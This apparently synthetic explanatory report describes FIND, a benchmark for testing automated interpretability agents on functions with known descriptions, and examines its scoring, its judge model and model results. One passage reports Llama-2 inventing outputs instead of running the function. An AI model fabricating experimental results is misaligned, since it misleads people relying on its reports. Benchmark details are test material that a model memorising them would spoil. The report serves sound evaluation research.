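# FIND: a benchmark for testing automated interpretability agents on functions with known descriptions

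## Why automatic descriptions of neural networks are hard to check

FIND (Function INterpretation and Description) is a benchmark for methods that explain in words what the parts of a neural network do. Researchers at MIT and Northeastern University published it in 2023. It contains 2,275 small computer functions with their correct descriptions, and it tests whether a language model can describe a function correctly only by running it on inputs and reading the outputs.

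This kind of work is part of mechanistic interpretability. In their review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) describe the field as an attempt to understand the computations behind a network's capabilities, and they expect progress to give people more assurance about how AI systems behave. That assurance depends on the descriptions being correct, which is hard to establish.

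### Neurons and what it means to describe one

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into numbers and passes them through a series of layers, each containing many neurons. A neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple fixed rule to the sum and outputs a single number, its activation. When the activation is high, researchers say that the neuron fires. Training sets the weights automatically, so no engineer decides what a particular neuron is for. Anyone with a copy of the network can read every activation on any input without knowing what the activations represent.

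Describing a neuron in words means stating which inputs make it fire and which do not. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) treat a description as a readable approximation of the function that takes an input and returns the neuron's activation. Their definition applies to any unit, meaning any part of a network that yields one number per input, such as a neuron, a weighted mixture of neurons, or a feature of a sparse autoencoder (an auxiliary network that researchers train to separate a layer's activations into more interpretable signals).

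Many researchers turned to such features because a single neuron often fires in several unrelated contexts. Which unit is the right one to describe is still an open question. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features, meaning roughly that explaining a behavior takes about as few neurons as features. Researchers also try to explain whole circuits, which are sets of network components that together carry out one task. Descriptions of neurons, features and circuits are all hard to check.

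Traditionally, researchers find out what a neuron does by looking at inputs on which it fires, forming a guess and trying further inputs. This is slow, and when OpenAI announced its own automatic method in 2023, it said that manual inspection is hard to apply to networks with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. Even the version of GPT-2 that OpenAI studied, which is small by current standards, has 307,200 neurons. At five minutes per neuron, one person would need about 25,600 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work, to inspect them all.

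### How an automatic method produces a label

The usual automatic method keeps the first half of the manual procedure but has a model make the guess. A toy example from Oikarinen and colleagues illustrates the steps. In it, a neuron fires on pictures of two dogs and a cat, but not on pictures of a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

1. Run all six pictures through the network and record the neuron's activation on each.
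2. Sort the pictures by activation and keep the top few, here dog, cat and dog. These are the exemplars, inputs that show how the neuron behaves.
3. Give the exemplars to a second model and ask what they have in common. A reasonable answer is "pets", and this becomes the neuron's label.

MILAN (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022, *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*) worked in this way on image networks. It represented each neuron by the 15 images that activated it most, with a mask on each image to mark the region responsible. A captioning model then wrote the description. It had been trained on human descriptions of about 20,000 units in seven vision models, with three annotators per unit describing what the marked regions had in common.

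For a new neuron with exemplars *E*, MILAN looked for the description *d* with the highest value of

log *p*(*d* | *E*) − *λ* log *p*(*d*).

The first term is high when a person would be likely to describe these regions with *d*. The second lowers the score of phrases that people would use for almost any neuron, which favors specific wording. The team set *λ* to 0.2. For example, one neuron in a scene classifier fired on patches of grass near animals but not on grass alone. Older methods with fixed lists of labels had no label for this pattern.

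Hernandez and colleagues used such labels to find neurons sensitive to human faces in networks trained on images with blurred faces, and to make a classifier more robust by deleting neurons that reacted to misleading text in pictures. But MILAN also mislabeled brass instruments as noodle dishes. Anyone who looks at the exemplars will notice that mistake, though other mistakes can't be seen in them.

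In May 2023, *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata et al.) applied the idea to text and added a score. GPT-4 read passages alongside a neuron's activations and wrote a short explanation. A model then predicted the neuron's activations from that explanation alone, and the score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations. OpenAI released explanations and scores for all 307,200 neurons. More than 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8, but OpenAI reported that the vast majority scored poorly.

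### How a plausible label goes wrong

In the toy case, both "pets" and "animals" fit the three exemplars. The picture of the bear would separate the two labels, because the neuron doesn't fire on it, but a model given only the top three pictures never receives it. Oikarinen and colleagues scored four candidate labels for this neuron on three common measures. Recall is the share of the pictures firing the neuron that fit the label. Precision is the share of the pictures fitting the label that fire the neuron. Intersection over union is the number of pictures that do both divided by the number that do at least one.

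| Label | Recall | Precision | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If a neuron responds to pets, the labels "pet" and "animal" both have perfect recall, because both cover everything the neuron responds to. The labels "dog" and "cat" both have perfect precision, though each leaves out other pets. In a very common check, human raters look at a neuron's top exemplars and say whether the label fits them. This amounts to measuring recall, so labels that are too broad score well.

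The choice of inputs can also be misleading. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most activated single neurons in BERT, an early language model from Google. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia were statements about dated events, such as a stadium negotiation on 16 June 2006, and those from novels described people pulling objects out of pockets and briefcases. A confident label based on any one of these collections would have been contradicted by the other two.

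Neuron 221 was typical. The neurons that the team annotated showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four collections. The team also replaced neurons with random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of all the neurons in the layer. Annotators agreed that there was a pattern in 82% of the top-ten lists for random directions, compared with 80% for real neurons and 14% for sentences drawn at random. Similarity among a neuron's exemplars is therefore weak evidence that the neuron represents what they share.

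A numerical score does not remove the problem. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, audited 300 of the explanations from Bills and colleagues that had scored 0.8 or more. For each explanation, they generated sentences that fitted it and searched a large body of text for passages on which the neuron fired. The neurons fired on 64% of the inputs that their explanations covered, and the explanations covered only 50% of the inputs on which the neurons fired. A neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in one test sentence but not on "Thursday" in another.

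Huang and colleagues also showed how a faulty explanation can get a high score. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", but its explanation reads "years 2000 and 2001". The score is based on ten passages, five with the highest activations and five drawn at random. The test reveals the error only if at least one of the random five contains "2001". If a fraction *n* of all passages contains it, the chance of that is 1 − (1 − *n*)⁵, or about 5*n* when *n* is small. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the test misses the error about 99.5% of the time. Within the audited group, the original score had a correlation of −0.1 with the measure that Huang and colleagues used. Because the group included only high scorers, the weak correlation is less strong evidence against the score than it seems, but a user who picked the best-scoring explanations would still have picked many bad ones.

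The underlying problem in these cases is that there is no known correct description to check against. Someone testing an image classifier can compare its output for a photograph with a correct label, such as "dog", that a person has supplied. A neuron in a trained network has no such label because nobody assigned it a meaning. Researchers have used a variety of substitute measures, with little agreement among them. In 2025, Oikarinen and colleagues brought evaluations from 19 studies into one mathematical framework and found that researchers often chose a measure without justifying it. They then tested whether each measure's score dropped when they deliberately spoiled the labels, either by deleting half the correct ones or by adding many false ones. Only five of 18 measures passed both versions of the test, which the team regards as a minimum requirement rather than proof that a measure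 is sound.

### Three ways of checking an interpreter

Here, an interpreter is any method or model meant to describe what a function or part of a network does. Researchers have checked interpreters against three kinds of standard, which support different conclusions.

A tester can write a description first, build a system that behaves accordingly, and see whether the interpreter recovers the description. The description is known to be correct because the system was built to fit it. Such a test can show that an interpreter is wrong, but it cannot show that the interpreter would do as well on a trained network, whose parts may have no short description. The systems built for these tests can be realistic. *InterpBench*, for example, is a collection of transformers, the type of network behind current language models, trained to contain circuits designed in advance.

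A tester can check a description by using it to predict what a trained network will do, then comparing the predictions with the network's actual behavior, as Bills and colleagues and Huang and colleagues did. This can expose a false description, but correct predictions on the chosen inputs don't establish that the description holds on other inputs, or that the network uses the concept the description names.

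**Agreement with human experts.** The tester compares the interpreter's account with one that researchers have published. This can show whether the interpreter reaches the same conclusions as specialists on a real research problem. It cannot show which account is right when they differ, or whether the interpreter worked out the answer or remembered it. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.1, the language model inside their interpreter, could recite the components of one well-known circuit without running any experiments.

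### Where FIND came from and what it is for

Tests with known answers existed before FIND, but they were small. Bills and colleagues had made 19 puzzles from artificial neurons, with a human baseline from one person. In *Explaining black box text modules in natural language with language models*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2023) built 54 modules, each of which gave high values to text close in meaning to a chosen phrase, such as "related to math". Their method recovered 88% of the phrases when it used text on the relevant subject and 67% when it used an unrelated collection. Because the 54 topics had much the same form, these results show little about how well an interpreter handles noise, exceptions to a rule or two operations in combination.

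Sarah Schwettmann and Tamar Rott Shaham led the work on *FIND*, which was meant to provide a larger and more varied test of automatic labels. The team called existing evaluation methods "limited and ad-hoc". The benchmark's functions work on numbers, strings of text and word meanings, and many contain deliberate irregularities. The other authors were Joanna Materzynska, Neil Chowdhury, Shuang Li, Jacob Andreas, David Bau and Antonio Torralba. Four of the eight authors had also worked on MILAN. The September 2023 preprint was titled *A Function Interpretation Benchmark for Evaluating Interpretability Methods*. The team presented the final version, *FIND: A Function Description Benchmark for Evaluating Interpretability Methods*, at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS that December.

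The interpreter has only black-box access to FIND's functions, meaning it can supply inputs and see outputs but cannot look inside. It can still experiment by choosing which inputs to try, and FIND introduced the automated interpretability agent (AIA) to make use of this. An AIA is a language model that chooses its own test inputs, reads the outputs, revises its hypothesis and then writes a description. In a fixed-exemplar method, by contrast, a language model must describe a function from exemplars that someone else has supplied.

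Gordon (2024), in the MIT article *AI agents help explain other AI systems*, gives the example of an artificial neuron selective for ground transportation. An agent might first test "tree", "happiness" and "car", notice the higher value for "car", and then test planes and boats to find out whether the neuron fires on vehicles in general. In the toy case of the pets neuron, an agent could have tested the neuron's response to the bear.

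Schwettmann and colleagues regard FIND as a test of abilities that are necessary but not sufficient for automatic interpretation. In their view, the final test of a method is whether it yields insights about real models that people can act on, and FIND does not measure this. It also doesn't cover the setting of most interpretability research, where researchers can examine or alter a network's internal parts.

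## How FIND builds its functions and scores a description

Each function in FIND is a separate Python script, which the interpreter can run but not read. Schwettmann and colleagues generated the functions automatically, starting from simple operations and adding complications to many of them. There are four families:

| Family | Functions | Make-up | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric | 1,000 | 850 single operations, 150 combinations of two | *x* → max(*x*, 0) |
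| String | 1,000 | 300 single operations, 700 combinations | "apple" → "elppa" |
| Entity modules | 200 | 140 single concepts, 60 pairs of concepts | high output for words related to winter sports |
| Relation modules | 75 | 25 plain, 50 with an exception | gemstone → its color |

The numeric and string functions are ordinary code. The other 275 are synthetic neural modules, in which a language model produces each output by following a prompt. They imitate parts of a trained network. An entity module behaves like a neuron that responds to a concept, and a relation module behaves like a component that retrieves a fact.

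### Numbers and strings

The basic numeric operations include straight lines, square roots, sine waves and max(*x*, 0), a rule known as ReLU that many networks apply inside their neurons. For each function the generator picks parameters at random, including a scale and an offset between −30 and 30. A combination adds or multiplies two operations. Function 470 in the dataset, for example, multiplies a polynomial by a bent line:

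*f*(*x*) = (−4.5*x*⁴ − 0.7*x*³ − 2.6*x*² + 0.4*x* + 3.9) × (−25.3 *r*(*x*) + 5.2),

where *r*(*x*) is *x* for positive inputs and 0.3*x* for the rest. An interpreter that tries 0, 1 and −1 receives 20.28, 70.35 and about −37.09, and countless other formulas would fit those three values.

Three further complications, including observation noise and approximation, each affect 15% of the numeric functions. Observation noise adds a random amount to the output, drawn from a normal, uniform or Poisson distribution, so the same input can give different results on different calls. Approximation replaces the formula with a small two-layer neural network trained on 10,000 of the formula's values.

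Domain corruption makes a function behave differently on part of its input range. The generator picks an interval and replaces the function's values, either inside or outside it, with values very close to the function's average. Some intervals are unbounded on one side, and the finite ones are 5 to 20 units long. The interpreter may test any number from −128 to 128, so a finite interval covers only about 2% to 8% of the range, and an interpreter that tests every 25th number can miss it.

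The interpreter learns from its prompt that the output could be noisy, that the function may combine several operations, and that the function may behave differently on some interval, whose bounds the interpreter should report. FIND therefore tests whether an interpreter can find an irregularity when told to look for one, whereas someone studying a real network would have to think to look without being told.

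String functions change a piece of text. The basic operations include reversing it, capitalizing it, replacing one letter with another, and advancing the last letter by one place in the alphabet, so that "abc" becomes "abd". This last operation comes from the letter puzzles that Douglas Hofstadter used to study analogy. FIND combines these operations by applying one to the output of another. For example, reversing "apple" gives "elppa", and replacing "a" with "b" then gives "elppb". The generator leaves out pairs that cancel each other, such as reversing twice.

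### A language model that plays the part of a neuron

The modules all run on Vicuna-13B, an open language model made by fine-tuning LLaMA. An entity module prompts Vicuna to return 1 if the input is related to a certain concept and 0 otherwise. The concepts come from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and range from chess and cryptocurrencies to the Middle Ages.

A plain 0 or 1 would be a poor imitation of a neuron, whose activation varies by degree. FIND therefore uses the scores behind Vicuna's answer. Before a language model writes anything, it computes a score, called a logit, for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The module takes the logits of "0" and "1", sets *p*₀ and *p*₁ to *e* raised to each of them, and returns

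*s* = *p*₁ / (*p*₀ + *p*₁).

The output *s* is the probability of "1" when "0" and "1" are the only options. For the concept "road transport", the input "car" gives 0.978, so Vicuna assigned "1" about 44 times the probability of "0". "Motorcycle" gives 0.952, "scooter" 0.535, "bicycle" 0.415, "train" 0.129 and "boat" 0.0004.

In the 60 paired modules, Vicuna should return 1 for a word related to either of two concepts, such as winter sports or plants. These modules stand in for neurons that respond to several unrelated things.

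Relation modules return a word or a quantity. A typical prompt tells Vicuna to return the capital if the input is a country and "undefined" otherwise. There are 25 such relations, including the composer of an opera, the habitat of an animal and the length of a river. Each has two corrupted versions that also return "undefined" for part of the domain. For the capitals module, one version makes an exception for Asia and the other for South America. In the South America version, "Peru" returns "undefined", just as a non-country would, so the interpreter has to recognize that this result is unexpected for a country.

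### How exact the known answers are

FIND depends on knowing the correct description of each function. For functions defined by code, such as the string functions, anyone can check the description by reading the script. Numeric functions that run on a small trained network are a partial exception, because the network only approximates the formula. The team trained the network on inputs between −100 and 100 but scores interpreters on inputs between −128 and 128. A ReLU network is made of straight segments, so past its last bend it continues in a straight line even where the formula curves.

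Each module's description is the instruction given to Vicuna, which Vicuna doesn't always follow. Schwettmann and colleagues measured how closely it followed the instructions using ten words that people had listed for each of the 140 single concepts, such as "humidity" for climate. The average output was 0.85 on a concept's own words and 0.08 on words from other concepts' lists.

The average conceals some weak modules. Five of the 140 scored below 0.5 on their own words:

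| Concept | Own words | Unrelated words |
|---|---|---|
| hiking | 0.384 | 0.018 |
| proteins | 0.399 | 0.072 |
| utilization and ownership | 0.402 | 0.206 |
| ratios and proportions | 0.446 | 0.155 |
| lighthouses | 0.493 | 0.010 |

A module that gives related words low scores can still be usable, because an interpreter can notice that unrelated words score even lower. The hiking module, for example, scores hiking words about 20 times as high as unrelated ones. The module for "the relationship of an element to its class" is arguably worse, because unrelated words average 0.708 and related words average 0.893. An interpreter could describe that module fairly accurately as responding to nearly everything, but FIND would count that description as wrong.

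Vicuna was right on 91.2% of inputs to the relation modules. An interpreter that receives a strange answer can't tell at once whether it has found a deliberate exception or a mistake by Vicuna. The modules may also have inherited biases that their descriptions omit. Schwettmann and colleagues suggest, for example, that a mathematics module might respond more strongly to "men" than to "women". An interpreter that reported this bias would be describing the module correctly, but the benchmark has no way to reward it.

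The known description is exact for most of the 2,000 functions made of code and approximate for the 275 modules. The modules are also the part of FIND most like the neurons people want to describe.

### Scoring code

For numeric and string functions the interpreter writes code as well as a description, and the benchmark runs that code against the real function. The numeric score is the normalized mean-squared error (NMSE). If *f* is the real function and *g* is the interpreter's version,

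NMSE = E[(*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*))²] / E[*f*(*x*)²],

where E is the average over inputs from −128 to 128. A perfect copy scores 0, and code that always returns 0 scores 1. The interpreter succeeds if the NMSE is below 0.1.

This threshold is much stricter for some functions than for others. For a sine wave of period 10 centered on zero, code that gets everything right except the period, using 10.2 instead, drifts out of step towards the ends of the range and clearly fails, with a score of about 0.73. For sin(*x*) + 30, code that returns 30 for every input misses the wave entirely but passes with a score of about 0.0006, because the large offset makes the denominator large. In function 470, the outputs grow so fast that the outer half of the range supplies over 99.9% of the denominator, so errors at inputs near zero hardly affect the score.

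A description can also pass while missing a corruption. Suppose the function returns the absolute value of *x*, except between 0 and 10, where it returns 64, its average over the full range. Code that returns the absolute value everywhere has an NMSE of about 0.024. Even if the corrupted interval had the maximum finite length of 20, the error would stay below 0.05. Researchers who care about corruptions can check the reported interval separately, an extension that Schwettmann and colleagues suggest.

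The benchmark scores string code more strictly. It runs the code on ten test inputs and counts a match only when the output is identical to the real function's. If the real function reverses a word and then turns "a" into "b", code that only reverses the word will match on "house" and fail on "apple".

### Scoring a written description

Comparing two descriptions is harder than comparing two outputs. The team tried the simplest approach, showing GPT-4 the interpreter's description alongside the correct one and asking how well they agree, but rejected it because GPT-4 overlooked small differences. It judged that "road transportation" and "transportation" described the same function, and it rated "maps countries to capitals" as highly similar to a description with an exception for South America. The team reports no error rate, but these examples are the kinds of error that FIND was built to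 expose.

FIND's unit test gives a judge model the interpreter's description and three examples of function behavior. One example comes from the function being described, and two distractors come from other functions of the same type. The judge picks the example that best fits the description. If the description is "maps countries to capitals", the options might be Germany → Berlin, Germany → Europe and ruby → red. For entity modules, the options are only words, such as "Athena", "skiing" and "GPU" for a module about Greek mythology. The judge does this for ten sets of three, and the score is the share it gets right.

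Guessing gives a score of one third on average. In its illustrated examples, FIND marks any score above one third as a success. This threshold is low, because a judge that chose at random would get four or more out of ten right about 44% of the time. A single function's score therefore means little unless it is well above chance.

The unit test can miss gaps in a description. For the capitals module with the South American exception, eight of the ten tests use ordinary cases such as Germany → Berlin, and the other two use the exception, for instance Peru → undefined and Argentina → undefined. The description "maps countries to capitals" omits the exception but still fits the eight ordinary cases.

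1. On the eight ordinary tests this description points to the right example every time, so a competent judge earns 0.8.
2. On the other two, the description doesn't fit Peru → undefined, but it may not fit the distractors either. A judge that guesses will be right a third of the time, which adds about 0.07 on average.
3. The expected score is therefore about 0.87, against 1.0 for a complete description.

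Missing the exception lowers the score by at most 0.2. This matters because the language models tested almost always missed it. Schwettmann and colleagues acknowledge the weakness and suggest adding more examples from the corrupted part. If five of the ten examples came from that part, the same incomplete description would score about 0.67.

The score also rarely penalizes labels that are too broad. Suppose an interpreter describes a module for road transport as responding to "transportation". This error can affect the score only if a distractor also relates to transport. About six of the other 139 single concepts do, including rail transport, aircraft and cycling. If the distractors come from two other single concepts chosen at random, one of those six will appear in about one test in twelve. In the remaining tests, the broad label works as well as the correct one. This is similar to the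 problem that Oikarinen and colleagues illustrated with "pet" and "animal".

The team nevertheless considers the unit test more sensitive than direct grading because a tester can design cases to isolate a particular behavior. For example, using "helicopter" as a distractor would separate "transportation" from "road transportation". But random distractors aren't chosen to isolate such differences.

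String functions get one score for the code and one for the description, and the description usually scores much higher. This is partly because the unit test is lenient, though writing a program and describing a rule may also be different skills. *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* (2025) gave models a similar black-box task and compared a score for the stated hypothesis with a score for reproducing the system's behavior. As the systems became more complex, the two scores followed the same trend for programs, but they diverged over some levels of complexity for formal languages and mathematical equations. FIND's two scores are therefore best kept separate.

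### The judge model

FIND uses a fine-tuned copy of Vicuna-13B to judge its unit tests, and releases the model with its training data. GPT-4 could do the job, but it was expensive, and nobody can reproduce its scores once OpenAI retires the version that produced them. The training set held 30,000 unit tests, split evenly between string functions, entities and relations. GPT-4 wrote the correct descriptions for them after being shown each function's code.

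To check the judges, the team gave them correct descriptions, for which a perfect judge would always choose the right example.

| Functions | Fine-tuned Vicuna | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Vicuna-13B before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strings | 0.956 | 0.900 | 0.680 | 0.345 |
| Entities | 0.981 | 0.964 | 0.955 | 0.390 |
| Relations | 0.998 | 0.952 | 0.888 | 0.400 |

The fine-tuned judge beats GPT-4 in every row, but the comparison favors it because its training data covered all of FIND's string functions and modules. Split evenly, the 30,000 tests come to about 10 for each string function, 50 for each entity module and 133 for each relation module, and the judge was trained on the whole set three times. Its figures of 0.956 to 0.998 therefore measure how well it handles correct descriptions of functions it was trained on, but not how it would do on new functions or on the vague and half-right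 descriptions that interpreters actually produce.

A comparison with people gives better evidence on the second point. The team hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to take the same unit tests as the judge, using descriptions that GPT-4 had written as an interpreter for 25 entity modules and 25 relation modules. Three people took each test. The average score for entities was 0.660 from the judge and 0.708 from the workers. For relations, the averages were 0.715 and 0.700. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores put the functions in the same order, was 0.904 for entities and 0.89 for relations. The judge's scores were not well above the human ones, as they should have been if it had been using its memory of the functions to make up for poor descriptions.

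The human check excluded string functions, which the team thought might require expertise or computational tools. String functions make up 1,000 of the 1,275 functions that the unit test applies to, so for most of these functions, the evidence for the judge's reliability comes from its accuracy on functions from its own training set.

Later work on fine-tuned judges gives some reason for caution about reusing FIND's judge. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2024) concluded that a judge fine-tuned on a single task becomes a classifier for that task, overfitted to its training data. That may be acceptable as long as the task remains FIND. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) tested judges trained on the answers of current models and found that most had difficulty with the answers of newer ones. FIND's judge was trained on descriptions that GPT-4 wrote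 in 2023. Because the judge is fixed, it will always treat the same description the same way, but a current model may word its descriptions quite differently, so anyone testing one on FIND would do well to repeat the comparison with people.

Direct grading has meanwhile come back into use with stronger models. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) used two language models to grade explanations of circuits and kept the lower of the two scores. Agreement with human graders, measured by kappa (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect), was 0.75 for the quality of the descriptions and 0.86 for accuracy on the task, compared with 0.80 and 0.96 between two human graders. Direct grading is evidently more workable than it was in 2023, but overall agreement doesn't establish that the judges would notice a missing exception or a label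 that is slightly too broad, the problems that led FIND's team to give up direct grading.

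## How language models did on functions and circuits with known answers

In 2023, Schwettmann and colleagues tested four language models on FIND: GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama-2, an open model from Meta. Each model worked as an agent alone, as a fixed-exemplar interpreter given ten inputs with their outputs, and in a combined set-up, where the agent started from the same ten inputs and could then try others. The team used exemplars only for the synthetic neural modules, so the numeric and string functions have scores only for agents working alone:

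| Model, working alone | Numeric code | String code | String descriptions | Entities | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Llama-2-70b | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Llama-2-13b | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.46 |

The last three columns are unit-test scores. Guessing gives 0.33, so the scores overstate how often the descriptions were informative enough to answer a test. Suppose the judge can either work out the answer from the description or has to guess. If it can work out the answer for a share *k* of the tests, the expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/3. Under this assumption, GPT-4's 0.56 on entities means that its descriptions were informative enough for only about 34% of the tests. The shares are 67% for relations and 73% for string descriptions.

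### Agents alone and agents with exemplars

The paper's introduction describes the agents as outperforming non-interactive methods. The scores for the modules support this only in part:

| Model | Entities: alone | Entities: fixed exemplars | Entities: both | Relations: alone | Relations: fixed exemplars | Relations: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
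| GPT-3.5 | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Llama-2-70b | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Llama-2-13b | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

On entities, every model did far better with fixed exemplars than with only its own experiments. Schwettmann and colleagues call this "a small improvement", but GPT-4 scored 0.33 higher. Letting GPT-4 run experiments as well did not raise its entity score. The best evidence that experimenting helps comes from the 75 relation modules, where GPT-4 scored 0.74 with exemplars alone and 0.92 when it could also experiment.

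The exemplars gave the interpreter a lot of help. Two of the ten for each function came from a list of related words that people had written, and the other eight were distractors. An interpreter of the climate module might receive "humidity" and "temperature" with high outputs beside eight unrelated words with low ones. Nobody has such a list for a neuron whose concept is unknown, and searching a dataset for exemplars might not turn up the right ones. The result shows that GPT-4 could usually name a concept when it had good inputs but often failed to find them by itself.

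The paper also reports that the best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately, which Gordon repeats as "almost half". It's unclear where this number comes from. The overall failure rate depends mainly on which score is used for string functions. Weighting GPT-4's solo scores by the number of functions in each family gives a failure rate of 42% if string functions are scored by their descriptions, and 68% if they are scored by their code. With the combined set-up's scores for the modules, the rates are 39% and 65%. The plain average of the four families, using string code, is a success rate of 47.5%, so the paper may have reported a success rate as a failure rate, though this could be a coincidence. The 48% may also come from counting functions individually against a pass mark, and the averages aren't enough to reconstruct that count.

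### A wrong description that passes

One of the dialogues printed in the paper shows GPT-4 investigating the function

*f*(*x*) = −4.5 tanh((2π/5.9)(*x* − 5.7)) + 5.2.

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped curve that climbs from −1 to 1. This function therefore stays near 9.7 for low inputs, drops steeply around *x* = 5.7 and stays near 0.7 after that. GPT-4 proceeded as follows:

1. It tried −129, −128, 0, 128 and 129. The first three outputs were about 9.7 and the last two were 0.7.
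2. It tried six more values and concluded that the change happened somewhere between −50 and 50.
3. It ran every whole number in that interval. The outputs included 8.05 at 5, 3.81 at 6, 1.23 at 7 and 0.76 at 8.
4. It wrote that the function falls between −6 and 0, with some noise, and equals 0.7 for all positive inputs.

GPT-4 searched sensibly, and the outputs showed exactly where the drop was, but GPT-4 put it in the wrong place. It also reported noise that the function does not have. Its code returns 0.7 at *x* = 0, but its first test of the function had returned 9.69995 there. GPT-4 could have caught the mistake by running its code on inputs it had already tried.

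FIND's rule for numeric functions would still count this answer as a success. The figures here were calculated for this report from the printed formula and code, not taken from the paper. Over the range from −128 to 128, the squared error adds up to about 521, with 97 from the interval between −6 and 0 and 424 from the positive inputs. The square of the true function adds up to about 12,602, so the NMSE is about 0.041, under the limit of 0.1. Code with a single abrupt drop could place the drop up to 16 units too early or too late and still pass. GPT-4's success rate of 0.33 on numeric functions may therefore include other descriptions that are wrong about a function's main feature.

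### Other failures in 2023

In a second printed dialogue, GPT-4 investigated the road transport module. It first tested "cat", "dog", "fish", "tree", "car" and "house", and only "car" scored high. It then tried other vehicles and settled on the description "ground transportation vehicles", which is slightly too broad because "train" had scored low.

Schwettmann and colleagues found that the models tended to begin with simple words such as "apple", "dog" and "car", which reveal nothing about a module for arachnids or *The New York Times*. If one word in a hundred relates to the concept, an agent that tries twenty random words will miss it about 82% of the time. The agents also stopped testing early. GPT-4 ran the function in an average of 4.1 rounds per dialogue, GPT-3.5 in 2.1 and the Llama-2 models in 1.4, although a single round could contain many inputs.

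The interpreters almost always missed the exceptions built into the corrupted relation modules. The team thinks limited sampling was the likely reason, and Rott Shaham gave a similar explanation in Gordon's article. This explanation is plausible for small exceptions. South America has 12 of the world's roughly 195 countries, so ten countries chosen at random would include none of them about half the time. It is less convincing for an exception covering Asia, which ten random countries would miss only about 5% of the time. An agent that tested fewer countries, or favored European ones, would miss it more often. An agent might also have received "undefined" for an Asian country and not recognized that this was odd.

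GPT-4 scored slightly higher on corrupted relations than on plain ones, even though it described them in much the same way. Schwettmann and colleagues attribute this to the leniency of the unit test. Leniency can explain why missing an exception lowers the score only a little, but not why the score would rise. The score may rise because plain relations also return "undefined" for unsuitable inputs. If a description mentions this, the judge may pick "Peru → undefined" even if the description omits the exception. The difference could also be chance, as there are only 25 plain relations and 50 corrupted ones.

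Llama-2 often invented outputs instead of running the function. In one example, Llama-2-13b was supposed to investigate a module for journalism. It made up outputs of 0.8 for "dog", 0.4 for "tree", 0.6 for "car" and 0.3 for "house", and concluded that the function responded to physical objects. The team tried several system prompts to get Llama-2 to do the task and used the best one. Llama-2's scores as an agent are therefore weak evidence of how well it could have reasoned from real outputs. The larger model's entity score rose from 0.34 to 0.61 when it received real outputs as exemplars.

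### Newer models and other hidden functions

Nobody appears to have published FIND scores for newer models, so the benchmark's results cover only models from 2023. Other researchers have since given language models similar problems, which help show how much a model gains from choosing its own inputs and how much from being given good ones.

In *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, a Princeton University team tested GPT-4o on hidden programs, formal languages (rules for which strings of symbols are allowed) and equations from economics. GPT-4o stopped improving after about ten random observations, while a Bayesian algorithm, which updates the probability of each hypothesis with every observation, kept improving up to 100. GPT-4o did better when it started with ten random observations and then chose its own queries. This is a fairer test of experimentation than FIND's comparison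 with hand-picked words, because nobody had picked the starting observations to be helpful.

The team then gave the data from GPT-4o's experiments to a second run of GPT-4o, which only read the data. The second run did worse than the first, so the benefit of experimenting did not come only from better data. But the second run also lacked the analysis that the first wrote between queries, which may account for some of the difference.

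People inspected 20 program failures and 20 equation failures, all from runs with observations only. In 17 of the program failures, GPT-4o had proposed a needlessly complicated rule. In 16 of the equation failures, it had neglected information in the data, much as GPT-4 did with the tanh function.

Wei, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *CodeARC*, set a stricter test with 1,114 hidden Python functions. An agent starts with ten examples, can see up to 30 in total and must write code that behaves identically. It can also submit code twice to a checker, which returns an input where the code fails if it finds one. FIND has no such checker. OpenAI's o3-mini did best of 18 models, solving 52.7% of the functions, while GPT-4o solved 28.7%. These figures rose to 59.5% and 37.8% when the agents could see the functions' original names, so some of what looks like inference from examples can come from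 the name. All 18 models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores don't show what current models can do.

An algorithm can also take over the choice of inputs. Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, had a language model propose many candidate programs for each CodeARC function. Their algorithm gives each candidate a weight and picks the input *x* on which the candidates disagree most. Formally, since each program gives one definite output, it maximizes

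−Σ *p*(*y* | *x*) log₂ *p*(*y* | *x*),

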